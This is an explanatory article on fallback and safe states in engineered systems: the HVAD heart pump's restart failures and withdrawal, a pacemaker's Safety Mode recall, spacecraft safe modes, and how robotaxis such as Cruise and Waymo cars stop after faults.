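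The HVAD pumps continuously and has no valve. If such a pump stops, blood flows back through it from the aorta into the ventricle, according to *Review and reflections about pulsatile ventricular assist devices from history to future*. With older pumps that imitated a heartbeat, the patient's own heart could still do some of the pumping, so a failure was not immediately life-threatening. But one of those older models failed 0.51 times per patient per year, about eight times the rate of 0.06 for an early continuous-flow pump.

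The HVAD's impeller, a rotor that moves the blood, floats without touching the housing while it spins. According to Medtronic's *Pump delay or failure to restart*, a change in the curvature of the impeller or housing in some pumps can bring the two into contact, and the friction makes the pump harder to restart. The defect does not stop a running pump, so it can stay hidden for years, as a stuck shutdown valve can. But nobody can test for it without stopping the pump and risking that it won't restart.

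Replacing the controller also stops the pump, because someone has to unplug the driveline from the old controller and connect it to the new one. *Controller and battery changes due to technical problems related to the HVAD®*, a single-hospital study, reported no deaths from technical problems but described these exchanges as high-risk because patients had no pump support until the new controller was connected.

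Controllers have an expected life of two years. After that, a small internal battery may be too weak to sound the alarm for a complete loss of power, although everything else still works. Medtronic's *Urgent Field Safety Notice* (2023) leaves doctors to decide for each patient whether a possibly silent alarm is more dangerous than stopping the pump to replace the controller.

### Complaints, deaths and withdrawal

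Medtronic stopped selling the HVAD in June 2021. *Stop New Implants of the Medtronic HVAD System* (2021), a letter from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), cites more deaths and neurological problems than with rival pumps, and the risk that a stopped pump would restart late or not at all. Medtronic's *Urgent Medical Device Communication Notification Letter* (2021) breaks down the 106 restart complaints it had received by April 2021.

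| Condition of the motor | Complaints | Deaths | Pumps removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sets of coils working | 26 | 4 | 5 |
| One set working (backup mode) | 80 | 10 | 8 |

The motor has two redundant sets of coils, so if the electrical connection to one fails, the other keeps the pump running. Yet three-quarters of the complaints came from pumps in this backup mode, which presumably only a minority of patients were using. One set of coils seems much better at keeping an impeller turning than at starting one that has stuck.

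By January 2026, Medtronic had counted 296 delayed or failed restarts among 23,027 pumps, with 73 related deaths. The 174 pumps with impellers from two manufacturing lots accounted for 48 of these events and 15 of the deaths. The estimated three-year risk of a stop followed by a delayed or failed restart was 31 per cent for those pumps and 0.4 per cent for pumps outside the affected lots.

### Leave it in or take it out

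About 4,000 people had an HVAD when sales stopped, and about 1,000 still did in January 2026. Replacing the pump requires another major operation. The FDA and Medtronic advise against removing a working pump as a precaution.

In *HVAD to Heartmate 3 Device Exchange* (2021), Cogswell, Cantor and colleagues studied 45 patients whose surgeons had replaced the HVAD with a rival pump. Estimated survival six months after the exchange was 73.8 per cent, compared with 79.0 per cent for patients who kept the HVAD. The difference probably overstates the danger of a planned exchange, because all 45 operations took place before the HVAD's withdrawal, when surgeons had little reason to replace a pump that was working well.

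Even so, the operation is hard to justify for most patients on the restart risk alone. Outside the affected lots, the chance that a restart problem would lead to death, replacement or permanent shutdown of the pump within three years was 0.1 per cent. For the worst two lots it was 27 per cent, so the decision is much less clear for those patients. Medtronic recommends an individual plan for each of them, and six remained in January 2026.

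Stroke is another reason to consider an exchange. *Contemporary Mechanical Support Devices for Temporary and Long-Term Applications* describes a trial of 446 patients in which 29.7 per cent of those with an HVAD had a stroke, compared with 12.1 per cent of those with an older competing pump. But Cogswell and colleagues compared overall survival, which already includes deaths from stroke.

Patients can reduce the restart risk without surgery by keeping the pump running. The FDA's *Recommendations for Patients and Health Care Providers* tell them to keep two power sources connected, never to disconnect both at once, and to carry charged batteries and a backup controller. For patients with pumps from the affected lots, Medtronic's *Urgent* (2023) letter asks staff to exchange controllers only where they can immediately support the patient's circulation another way, and to consider beforehand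 factors such as the patient's distance from hospital.

Medtronic has also changed how the controller tries to free a stuck impeller. The standard controller makes up to 30 attempts, raising the voltage gradually to a maximum of 13 volts. According to Medtronic, the new software, which the FDA approved in May 2025, makes two gradual attempts and then up to 28 more that apply the full 13 volts at once. The new software may not restart every pump.

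Before the new software, staff could consider disconnecting and reconnecting the power if a pump would not start. Medtronic's October *Urgent Field Safety Notice* (2025) tells them not to do this after five failed starts, because with the new controller it returns the sequence to the two gentler attempts. Staff who remember only the old advice could delay the restart.

### The Accolade pacemaker's Safety Mode

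A pacemaker sends small electrical pulses through a lead to make the heart beat when its natural rhythm is too slow. Some patients need this only occasionally. Others are pacing-dependent, meaning they have no adequate rhythm of their own, and their hearts may stop if pacing stops.

Boston Scientific's Accolade pacemakers have a fallback called Safety Mode. It uses separate, minimal hardware that works without the main processor, program or memory, according to Boston Scientific (2026). An error in the main software therefore cannot disable it, whereas on Ariane 501 a shared error disabled both guidance units. If the pacemaker resets three times within about 48 hours, it switches to Safety Mode permanently, and doctors need to replace the pacemaker.

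A battery fault made some pacemakers built before September 2018 switch to Safety Mode too often. Their batteries had unexpected concentrations of lithium salts, which could raise the battery's internal resistance as it ran down. The voltage lost inside a battery equals the current multiplied by its resistance, so a task that needed more current, usually radio communication, could pull the supply below the minimum and cause a reset. Boston Scientific's *Urgent Field Safety Notice* (2024) reported that about 70 per cent of switches to Safety Mode happened while staff were checking the device in a clinic.

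Nobody can adjust the pacing settings in Safety Mode, and several differ greatly from the usual ones.

| Setting | Usual default | Safety Mode | Possible problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum rate | 60 a minute | 72.5 a minute | Can disturb the timing between the heart's chambers |
| Weakest signal treated as a heartbeat | 2.5 millivolts | 0.25 millivolts | Signals from muscles can pass for heartbeats |
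| Pulse | 3.5 volts for 0.4 milliseconds | 5 volts for 1 millisecond | Can make muscles twitch and drains the battery faster |

A pacemaker withholds its pulse when it detects a natural heartbeat. In Safety Mode it measures the signal between the tip of the lead and its own metal case. The two are typically 10 to 15 centimetres apart in such a circuit (Salukhe, Wright and colleagues, 2008, *A Fortuitous Syncope*), so the pacemaker also picks up electrical activity in the chest muscles. Because the detection threshold is ten times lower than usual, an arm movement can produce a signal that stops the pulses. A patient with some natural rhythm may not notice, but a pacing-dependent patient can faint or die. *Safety of a pacemaker mode intended to protect patients* (Bahbah, Hauser and colleagues, 2025) reports that Boston Scientific warned of pauses of about 20 seconds in an earlier family of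 its pacemakers with the same fallback.

Boston Scientific used the case as an electrode because some patients' leads have only one. High sensitivity also makes the device less likely to miss a weak natural beat and send a pulse on top of it. Such a pulse can occasionally start a dangerous rhythm. Settings chosen for each patient might have avoided the pauses, but the fallback would have needed its own reliable way to store those settings.

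The fallback, Safety Mode, did not depend on the processor, but it still drew on the battery, which was the part that had failed. For the same lead, a pulse's energy is proportional to its duration times the square of its voltage, so a Safety Mode pulse uses about five times as much energy as one at the usual default settings. Boston Scientific warns that the battery reserve, meant to last three months while doctors arrange a replacement, may run out sooner.

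Removing a pacemaker that is in Safety Mode is risky too. The pacemaker's case completes the electrical circuit, so pacing can stop when the surgeon lifts the device out of the chest. Signals from the surgeon's electric cutting tool can also stop the pulses. Holding a magnet over a pacemaker is normally a simple remedy for this interference, because it makes the device pace at a fixed rate whatever it detects, but Safety Mode turns that response off.

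### The recalls of 2024 to 2026

In December 2024, Boston Scientific identified about 203,000 pacemakers at increased risk, with 697 confirmed malfunctions and two deaths. The company recommended prompt replacement only for patients whom Safety Mode could harm and who had four years or less of battery life left. Replacing every device would have meant surgery for many people because of a fault that had affected 0.4 to 2 per cent of devices after nine years, depending on the type.

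The FDA put the recall in its most serious class. An update in August 2025 was meant to turn off the pacemaker's wireless radio when the battery's resistance became too high. This is fail-soft design because the patient loses remote monitoring but keeps normal pacing. The software recalls covered more than a million pacemakers, according to Cardiovascular Business's *FDA details Class I recalls for more than 1 million pacemakers*.

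The update did not always turn the radio off completely, and a nearby magnet could make it turn the radio off unnecessarily. Boston Scientific released a corrected version in March 2026. By then it had reported four deaths and 2,557 serious injuries, according to the FDA's *Pacemaker Correction*. Many of these injuries were probably early replacement operations, which the company had called the most common outcome.

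The corrected software's battery test can flag pacemakers that do not need replacing, which could lead to unnecessary surgery. Even with the update, a clinic check with a handheld wand can trigger Safety Mode in some patients who depend on pacing.

In *Safety of a pacemaker mode intended to protect patients*, Hauser, Kapphahn-Bergs and colleagues (2025) searched FDA reports from 2021 to 2024 for harm involving four manufacturers' backup modes. Of 574 major events, 525 involved Boston Scientific's Safety Mode. That alone does not show that Safety Mode is worse than the others, because the battery fault sent more of Boston Scientific's pacemakers into backup mode, and the reports do not show how many devices of each make were in use. The causes of fainting are better evidence. Reports described withheld pacing in 204 of the 349 fainting events in Safety Mode, but in none of those involving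 the Abbott and Medtronic modes. Hauser and colleagues conclude that Safety Mode may be unsafe for patients who depend on pacing, even though the pacemaker is still running.

### Alarms and the time to act

An alarm protects a patient only if someone can act on it in time:

time to detect the fault + time for someone to respond + time to restore the function < time until serious harm.

The HVAD heart pump's "critical battery" alarm means that less than five minutes of power remain, according to *Left Ventricular Assist Devices 101*, a guide for general cardiologists and primary care doctors. That is enough time for a patient to connect a charged battery from a bag, but probably not to fetch one from home, so the alarm offers little protection to patients who don't carry spares.

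When the heart pauses, people usually lose consciousness within about ten seconds, so no alarm could bring help in time for a patient who depends on pacing. Boston Scientific's system can alert the clinic when a monitored pacemaker enters Safety Mode, but the alert helps only if doctors replace the device or bring the patient into hospital before a pause happens.

Backup equipment also has to be usable by whoever is present. A nurse can squeeze a resuscitation bag until someone finds another ventilator. The HVAD has no comparable device that a relative could use at home, so Medtronic wants planned controller exchanges done in a clinic.

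An alarm can cause harm if it prompts the wrong action. A worn-out internal battery in the HVAD's controller triggers a "controller fault" alarm, which does not mean that the pump is about to stop. Medtronic worries that patients will change the controller at home and so stop a pump that was running normally. It therefore suggests considering a planned exchange before the alarm sounds, and the controller displays an instruction for patients to call their doctor.

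Silencing an alarm should not disable anything else. Staff who programme a spare controller for the HVAD heart pump can press a button to silence the "VAD stopped" alarm while no pump is attached. The button also prevents the controller from starting a pump automatically until someone powers the controller down. Medtronic's January 2025 *Urgent Field Safety Notice* reports 14 complaints in which staff connected a patient to a controller with this setting and the pump did not start. All 14 pumps restarted after staff switched to a controller without the setting, but four patients suffered serious harm, including a cardiac arrest.

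## Spacecraft safe modes: a planned state between working and off

When a heart pump stops, a nurse or relative may be able to act within minutes. Nobody can reach a spacecraft at Jupiter, and a radio message and its reply take more than an hour. When New Horizons was near Pluto in 2015, the round trip took nine hours, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *New Horizons back on course for Pluto following weekend mishap*. In November 2026, NASA (2026) announced events to mark Voyager 1 reaching one light-day from Earth, where each exchange takes two days.

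A spacecraft cannot wait safely with everything switched off. Its solar panels would drift away from the Sun, its batteries would run down and its propellant could freeze. With the radio off, it could not receive a command to restart. Losing control of its orientation can be almost as bad. In July 2026 the Link satellite, on its way to raise the orbit of NASA's Swift telescope, developed thruster trouble and began to spin. *Private mission to rescue NASA's aging telescope runs into its own trouble* (Dunn, 2026) reports that the operators could not control the spin, which was disrupting communication.

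Engineers therefore design a safe mode, in which the spacecraft does only what it needs to survive and stay in contact.

### From fault to safe mode

Onboard monitors compare voltages, temperatures, rotation rates and the computer's own activity with set limits. When a reading is outside its limits, the software usually tries a small remedy, such as resetting a unit or switching to a spare. Safe mode is for faults these remedies do not cover. On the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter, it is the programmed precaution for any condition that has no more specific response, according to NASA JPL's *Rebooting Resembles February Event* (2009).

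The computer then stops the science programme and often restarts. It turns off nonessential equipment, turns the solar panels towards the Sun and points an antenna at Earth. Like the pacemaker's Safety Mode, the stored software that takes over is simpler than what it replaces, so less of it can go wrong. The spacecraft stays in this state until it receives commands.

NASA's Juno went through this sequence twice on 4 April 2025, once about an hour before its closest approach to Jupiter and again 45 minutes after it. NASA JPL's *NASA’s Juno Back to Normal Operations After Entering Safe Mode* (2025) reports that the computer rebooted, turned off nonessential functions and pointed the antenna at Earth, as designed. Both events happened as Juno flew through Jupiter's radiation belts, which are the suspected cause. The instruments stayed off for the rest of the flyby.

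### What the state has to provide

A spacecraft in safe mode is usually required to be power-positive, thermally stable and able to receive commands (Pujari, Imken and Lightsey, 2019, *Exploration of Safing Event Models for Interplanetary Spacecraft*).

Power-positive means that the panels collect at least as much energy as the spacecraft uses. Suppose a spacecraft spends 40 minutes of each two-hour orbit in the planet's shadow. The panels then have 80 minutes to collect two hours' worth of energy, so they must produce at least 1.5 times the average load, or 900 watts for a load of 600 watts. If safe mode halves the load, they need to produce only 450 watts. Panels that produce 900 watts when they face the Sun directly can still produce 450 watts when tilted 60 degrees away. Shedding load therefore makes precise pointing less important, which helps if the fault is in the pointing system.

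A spacecraft is thermally stable when every part stays within its temperature limits in the chosen orientation, including the side that always faces the Sun. For communication, designers must choose between a wide-beam antenna, which tolerates poor pointing but carries data slowly, and a narrow-beam antenna, which needs accurate pointing.

The state also has to last long enough for people to respond. The European space telescopes Herschel and Planck had to survive any week without contact from the ground, according to Thales Alenia Space's *FDIR variability and impact on avionics* (2011). If nothing major had failed, they also had to continue their missions through any 48 hours without contact. They kept operating through lesser faults, and had a survival mode more basic than safe mode. At Torrance, by contrast, ExxonMobil had set no limits for remaining in Safe Park.

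One safe mode may not suit every stage of a mission. Lagadec, Cruz Chambel de Aguiar and Rudolph (2023) tested designs against four situations, including the fast spin just after a spacecraft separates from its rocket and a failure while it brakes in the atmosphere of Venus. During braking, the thin air pushes hard on the solar panels, so a good orientation for power may be difficult to hold.

A safe mode can also stop working as the spacecraft ages. The European gamma-ray observatory Integral had a safe mode that used thrusters to turn it back towards the Sun. After the thrusters failed, the safe mode no longer worked, and on one occasion the team had three hours to save the spacecraft. An ESA account republished by SpaceWar describes how the team then disabled the old safe mode and wrote a new one that uses reaction wheels, spinning wheels that turn the spacecraft when they change speed.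 The old safe mode was almost entirely built into the hardware, which nobody could alter in orbit.

### Mars Global Surveyor: an orientation that overheated the battery

NASA lost Mars Global Surveyor in November 2006, after ten years of operation, because an attempt to correct a harmless discrepancy went wrong. Its two redundant control systems each stored the angle at which to point the main antenna in contingency mode, the spacecraft's form of safe mode. In September 2005 operators updated the two copies at different times and with slightly different precision. A later memory readout revealed the mismatch, and in June 2006 they sent a correction to the wrong memory addresses.

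NASA's *Mars Global Surveyor (MGS) Spacecraft Loss of Contact* (2007), a preliminary report from an internal review board, finds that this command both disabled the limits on how far a solar array could turn and corrupted the antenna direction for contingency mode. Neither error caused trouble until 2 November, when controllers commanded the arrays to move away from the Sun to control their temperature.

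| What happened | Software response | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| A solar array reached its mechanical stop | Registered a stuck array and entered contingency mode | The new orientation exposed one of the two batteries to the Sun |
| That battery overheated | Treated the heat as a sign of overcharging and cut charging short on each orbit | The other battery had to supply most of the power |
| The other battery could not recharge enough | None that restored the balance | Both batteries ran down, probably within 12 hours |
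| The spacecraft tried to contact Earth | Used the corrupted antenna direction | Controllers could not find out about the heat or the power loss |

A scheduled 13-minute contact gave controllers their last chance to see what was happening. The spacecraft sent many alarms, but its data also showed that the array was turning freely on a backup drive controller and that there was no immediate danger. Two hours later, the main receivers detected no signal. Other equipment at the ground stations had recorded a faint signal within hours of the first alarms, but the team did not find the recording until the following week. NASA ended the search in January 2007.

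The software had used an orientation meant for a spacecraft with a stuck array, although this spacecraft's array could still move. But the orientation exposed the battery to sunlight, so it would probably have endangered a spacecraft with a stuck array too. NASA JPL's *Report Reveals Likely Causes of Mars Spacecraft Loss* notes that the programmed safety response did not include making sure the orientation was thermally safe.

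The wrong addresses were also a common-cause failure. One command both led to the fault that triggered contingency mode and disabled the radio link that contingency mode depended on. Like a blocked sensor line on a refinery vessel, the bad antenna setting stayed hidden until the spacecraft needed that setting. A memory readout had revealed the original mismatch, so a second readout after the correction might have revealed the much larger error.

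The board found that the team had followed its procedures but that the procedures were inadequate. NASA had cut the mission's budget and staff during its extensions, and the board thought such cuts can raise risk, though it found no direct evidence that they caused this loss. It said periodic reviews should have checked whether the stored settings still suited the spacecraft's current condition. It was also preparing recommendations for other missions, including reviewing non-routine changes to stored data more closely and checking contingency modes for overheating.

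### New Horizons: ten days before Pluto

New Horizons entered safe mode on 4 July 2015, ten days before it was due to fly past Pluto. The main computer was compressing earlier observations to free space on the data recorder while the team was writing the flyby commands into its permanent memory. Together the two jobs overloaded the processor, so the spacecraft switched to its backup computer and entered safe mode. NASA found a "hard-to-detect timing flaw" in the sequence of commands, but no hardware or software fault.

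The switch cut off the signal because the main computer's side of the spacecraft had been transmitting it. Engineers knew that the backup side would take about an hour to start, and they found its signal when they expected it. The silence lasted 81 minutes, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *The lost 81 minutes. Is New Horizons spacecraft ready for Pluto flyby?*

Alan Stern, who led the mission, chose not to resume observations until the flyby programme began on 7 July, so that the team could concentrate on loading and checking it. Lakdawalla (2015), in *New Horizons "back in action" after safe mode event*, reports that the decision meant losing 30 of the 496 observations planned between 4 July and the end of the close approach. None of the 30 was necessary for the mission's main goals. The choice was sound because the lost pictures would have been taken from 8 or 9 million miles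 away, while a faulty flyby programme could have lost pictures taken from 100 times closer.

About 71 hours passed between the loss of signal and the planned restart of science. Signals took nine hours to make the round trip, so engineers had time to send a command and wait for the result fewer than eight times.

### When stopping the engine loses the mission

Safe mode would have been disastrous during the flyby, because the spacecraft would have left Pluto far behind before anyone on Earth could respond. For those days the spacecraft used an "encounter mode", in which it could not enter safe mode in this way. If the computer reset, it would restart and rejoin the stored timetable in about seven minutes. The team planned each top-priority observation more than once, at least seven minutes apart, so that one reset could not spoil every attempt.

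Resuming the timetable without diagnosing the fault is riskier than waiting, because the next command may cause the same fault. Engineers accept that risk when waiting would certainly make the mission fail.

Orbit insertion presents the same choice in an even harder form. A spacecraft usually reaches a planet too fast for the planet's gravity to hold it, so it has to brake as it passes. Let *E* be the escape speed at the braking point and *A* the speed at which the spacecraft would approach if the planet had no gravity. Treating the braking as instantaneous, the smallest reduction in speed that leads to capture is:

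√(*E*² + *A*²) − *E*

For a typical arrival at Mars, *E* is about 4.75 kilometres a second and *A* is about 2.7, so the minimum is 0.71 kilometres a second. If the planned burn is 1 kilometre a second, a fault response that stops the engine before 71 per cent of the braking is complete leaves the spacecraft in orbit around the Sun. The mission may then be lost even though the spacecraft is warm, powered and in contact.

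Engineers therefore disable or change the usual response during such a burn. They can widen a monitor's limits, or have a second computer ready to continue the burn if the first fails. If the engine does stop, stored commands can restart it, provided the computer has kept a record of how much braking remains. Airbus' *AOCS/GNC Autonomy & FDIR* (2019) lists orbit insertion among a mission's critical phases and calls for a fail-operational strategy even after a critical failure, such as the loss of the on-board computer.

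Disabling every protection would be a mistake, because a burn in the wrong direction can be worse than no burn. When Japan's Akatsuki reached Venus in December 2010, a propulsion fault disturbed its orientation. The on-board software stopped the engine less than three minutes into a planned 12-minute burn, and the spacecraft flew past the planet. Continuing the burn might also have failed, because the engine was already malfunctioning. Stopping left Akatsuki able to try again, and it entered orbit five years later using its smaller thrusters.

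Mission planners can also choose a route on which an early stop does less harm. BepiColombo, a European and Japanese mission, reached Mercury on 21 November 2026 and began a 37-minute braking burn. It had turned away from Earth for the manoeuvre, as planned, so controllers could not watch or intervene. When contact resumed, they found it in safe mode and the burn had ended early. ESA's *BepiColombo safely in Mercury orbit despite unexpected challenge* attributes the early end to a software glitch.

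The spacecraft had completed about 77 per cent of the planned change in speed and was in a 75-hour orbit instead of a 58-hour one. According to GeekRadar's *BepiColombo’s braking burn fell short. Its new orbit takes 17 hours longer* (2026), the spacecraft had approached slowly enough for Mercury's gravity to hold it for a while even without braking. In the formula, *A* was close to zero, so the minimum for capture was also close to zero, and the burn that was completed made the capture last.

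The team confirmed the orbit 5 hours and 36 minutes after the burn began, according to Emily B (2026), in *BepiColumbo Orbits Mercury Despite Curtailed Insertion Burn*. Controllers had already planned to lower the orbit through a series of shorter burns, which uses less propellant than a single long burn. They could make up the shortfall by changing those burns, without adding any, and kept the 9 December date for separating the mission's two orbiters. ESA and Airbus are still investigating the software. The same glitch during a faster arrival could have ended the mission, so the outcome is better evidence for the choice of route than for the way the burn ended.

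### How often it happens

Travis Imken of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and co-authors collected 240 safe mode events from 21 interplanetary spacecraft, beginning with Galileo, launched in 1989. Pujari and colleagues fitted statistical distributions to these records. On average, events were 245 days apart and recovery took about 56 hours. A typical spacecraft would therefore enter safe mode about three times in two years and spend about 1 per cent of its time in safe mode or recovering from it.

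Averages don't show that safe modes cluster or that recovery times vary greatly. The fitted distribution gives a 16 per cent chance of another safe mode within 30 days of the last, compared with 12 per cent if the risk stayed constant. Roughly three-quarters of recoveries end within three days, but in the fitted model about 5 per cent form a separate group that takes around nine days.

Spacecraft differ too much in how often they enter safe mode for one average to be a good forecast. Cassini's safe mode in November 2010 was only its second in more than six years at Saturn, according to NASA JPL's *Engineers Assessing Cassini Spacecraft*.

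| Spacecraft | Period | Safe modes | Average interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassini | 2004 to 2010, at Saturn | 2 | Over 3 years |
| Juno | July 2016 to April 2025, at Jupiter | 4, two on one day | About 2 years |
| Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter | November 2006 to June 2009 | 6 | About 5 months |

Mission planners allow for more lost time than the average. The team running the Kepler space telescope allowed for losing up to 12 days of science a year, or about 3 per cent, according to NASA JPL's *Kepler experienced 'safe mode' event* (2010). For a proposed six-year Mars orbiter, Pujari and colleagues simulated a million missions with each of three models. To cover 99.7 per cent of them, planners would have to allow for 82 to 85 days out of action.

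Lost time can matter more on a spacecraft with electric propulsion, which may need to run its weak engines for weeks or months at a stretch. If safe mode interrupts the thrust at the wrong point, the journey can lengthen by more than the interruption itself. This is another reason to avoid unnecessary safe modes, but a spacecraft that keeps operating through more faults risks letting a real one get worse.

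### Returning to normal

A safe mode leaves the fault unexplained, so people on the ground normally diagnose it before they restore anything. They start by checking the engineering data to see whether power, temperatures and pointing are stable, and the record of which monitor triggered the safe mode. When the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter rebooted in June 2009, its team first established that the batteries were full and that the spacecraft was at a safe temperature and pointing at the Sun. The team then began to bring the orbiter back and expected science to resume the following week.

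Controllers usually restore a faster radio link next, because a full diagnosis may need more data than the safe-mode connection can carry. Juno's team had restored high-rate transmission by 9 April 2025, five days after the spacecraft twice entered safe mode, and was running checks on the flight software. The team planned to retrieve the stored science data over the following days.

Controllers then restore the computers and instruments in stages, because if they switched everything on together and the fault returned, they would not know which part had caused it. They also need a new timetable, because the old one contains commands for times that have passed. On New Horizons, the team reloaded the flyby programme and had the spacecraft send back checksums, short numbers calculated from the stored commands, to confirm that the copy was correct.

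Much of the recovery time is spent waiting rather than making repairs. If a spacecraft has a scheduled contact only every three days, a fault at a random moment goes unnoticed for about a day and a half on average. Pujari and colleagues suggest more frequent contacts, and software that can diagnose more on board and send better information. Either would shorten the wait without letting the spacecraft resume normal operation by itself.

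Controllers sometimes have to hurry anyway. Galileo went into safe mode on Thanksgiving Day in 1999, shortly before a flyby of Jupiter's moon Io. To save the flyby, engineers retyped and resent every command sequence without error.

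## Robotaxis that stop in the road

A spacecraft in safe mode can drift for days without a collision, but a driverless taxi that stops because of a fault is usually in traffic. Its designers therefore have to decide where it should stop as well as when.

### The minimal risk condition

The engineering society SAE International, which defines the levels of driving automation in a document called J3016, uses the term "minimal risk condition" for the state a car should reach when it can't go on. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' rules, *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, define this as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Engineers call the movement that gets the car there a minimal risk manoeuvre. At level 3, a person in the car has to be ready to take over, but at level 4, which covers robotaxis, the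 car must reach the condition by itself.

A car can reach a minimal risk condition without being in a safe state. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) points out that, despite the condition's name, the risk does not have to be minimal, and that J3016 disclaims any safety scope. *Minimal risk condition* (BSI, 2020) records that the British standards body defined the condition in January 2020 as one in which the likelihood of a collision "is minimised", but by June required only that it reduce the risk.

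J3016 also lets the condition vary with the type of failure. Stanford CIS (2022), a blog post from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, objects that this makes level 4 circular, because if the condition is whatever stop the damaged car can still manage, any car that stops has met it. The post proposes separating the stop a car can attain from the stop people should expect of it. If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, nobody could do better than stop in the lane, so the car has succeeded. If a collision with a deer destroys the sensors, the car may again only be able to stop in its lane, but it has failed because a working driving system could have reached the shoulder.

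### What each kind of stop needs

ISO (2024), an international standard for these manoeuvres, distinguishes a straight stop, a stop in lane and a stop on the shoulder. A car with a milder fault may also be able to leave the road or finish its trip.

| Response | What has to work |
|---|---|
| Stop straight ahead | Brakes and their power supply |
| Stop in lane | Brakes, steering and enough sensing to follow the lane |
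| Pull to the side | All of these, plus sensing to the side and rear and a reliable record of where the road edge is |
| Leave the road, for example for a car park | Nearly all normal driving, including turns and junctions |
| Finish the trip | The whole driving task, perhaps at a lower speed or within tighter limits |

A car needs more working equipment to reach a better stopping place, so the most badly damaged cars have the worst options. At Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, a car with a tolerable fault in a safety system could finish its trip, and one with a more serious fault would pull over. A car that completely lost its main driving system would stop quickly in its lane.

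The right choice also depends on the surroundings. *Minimal risk condition*, a European glossary entry from Connected Automated Driving, suggests that a car on a highway with a minor sensor fault stop on the hard shoulder, and that a slow city shuttle with a damaged forward lidar (a laser sensor) stop immediately.

### Cruise, 2 October 2023

At about 9:29 p.m., a Cruise car with nobody inside and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light in San Francisco. A pedestrian was crossing ahead of them against the signal. She had passed the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's when the Nissan hit her and threw her back. The times below come from Cruise (2024), a public filing that includes an investigation by the engineering firm Exponent.

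| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph (35 km/h) |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car's software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) |
| 1.78 | It stops with her underneath |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over |
| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel rotation triggers another stop |
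| 8.8 | It comes to rest |

The car dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h) because its software had misclassified a frontal impact as a side impact. The software located the impact using tracking data from just before it, when the lidar could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. It therefore placed her beside the car. The car would have made an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but after a side impact it was programmed to move to the outermost lane and stop there.

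The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the lane's edge in the wrong place, so the software did not accept the position. If either the impact location or the map had been right, the car would probably have stayed where it was.

A side camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs the whole time, but the software did not track them. Her body resisted the car's movement, which made one wheel turn more than the others. A monitor for a different problem treated the difference as a fault and stopped the car. Koopman reports that the car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet (30 metres).

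Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, which suggests a problem with the design. It concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too. But an attentive driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on.

After the impact, the car paused for only a twentieth of a second before it began pulling over. Cruise's remote staff connected to it within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that a brief wait for remote help is justified after any collision, and suggests that public criticism of robotaxis blocking traffic may have pushed Cruise to get its cars moving quickly. When emergency crews arrived, they asked the remote staff to keep the car still while they freed the pedestrian.

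Cruise commissioned and partly redacted the investigation, and Koopman advises readers to assume that it shows the company in the best possible light. Even so, the investigation's account of the second movement is damaging to Cruise. California suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October and accused it of failing to disclose the dragging.

### When to stay and when to move

The Cruise collision shows the danger of requiring a car always to clear the lane, but requiring it always to stay put would be dangerous on a railway crossing and often on a fast road. Exponent uses a reaction time of two to three seconds for drivers who meet an unexpected hazard at night. A driver who takes 2.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 37 metres to stop at 25 mph and about 130 metres at 65 mph. If a robotaxi is standing 60 metres beyond a bend, a driver coming round the bend can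 therefore stop in time at 25 mph on a city street, but could have a fatal collision at 65 mph on a motorway.

A better rule depends on whether the car may have hit someone. After contact with anything it has not identified, the car should stay still until its sensors or a person can confirm that nobody is underneath or close beside it. This check, which Koopman asks for before any movement, works like the hold points that the Torrance refinery needed before workers opened equipment. After a fault with no collision, the car should leave the lane if it can still detect whether the way is clear.

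This leaves some cases, such as a collision on a motorway, where either staying or moving could kill someone. A remote assistant can help only if they answer within seconds.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many traffic lights. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But the cars sometimes also sent a request for a person to confirm that it was safe to go.

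According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals on the day of the San Francisco power outage. The requests were so numerous that a backlog formed, and the delays added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of several cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

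City officials asked residents to stay off the roads to keep them clear for emergency crews. Waymo then paused its service and told its cars to pull over and park, so it could return them to depots in waves. It says this kept the cars from obstructing emergency vehicles at the peak of the recovery. Waymo does not say in its account whether the cars had obstructed any earlier, how many cars waited, or for how long.

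Waymo said it had set up the checks out of caution when its fleet was small, and was adapting them to its present size. It began sending cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross junctions where the traffic lights were out "more decisively". It also promised to revise its emergency plans and its training for fire and police crews.

### How a fleet turns caution into a blockage

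California's rules distinguish a remote driver, who steers and brakes in real time, from a remote assistant, who gives the car information or advice. One assistant can serve many cars because the cars rarely need help at the same time.

Suppose 20 assistants take 30 seconds over each request, so that together they answer 40 a minute. If cars send 30 requests a minute, the wait is usually short. If a power cut raises that to 60, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After a quarter of an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the last one will get its answer in seven and a half minutes. The backlog eventually levels off, because a waiting car sends no new requests, but by then much of the fleet is standing in the road. (These figures are illustrative.)

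Stopped robotaxis also block each other, as the law professor Bryant Walker Smith noticed in pictures of the power cut. To clear such a jam, the operator may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if its system handles each car separately. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith also speculates that a poor method of sorting and assigning requests for help could make delays worse than a staff shortage alone would. If the power cut had also taken down the mobile networks, the cars might have received no help.

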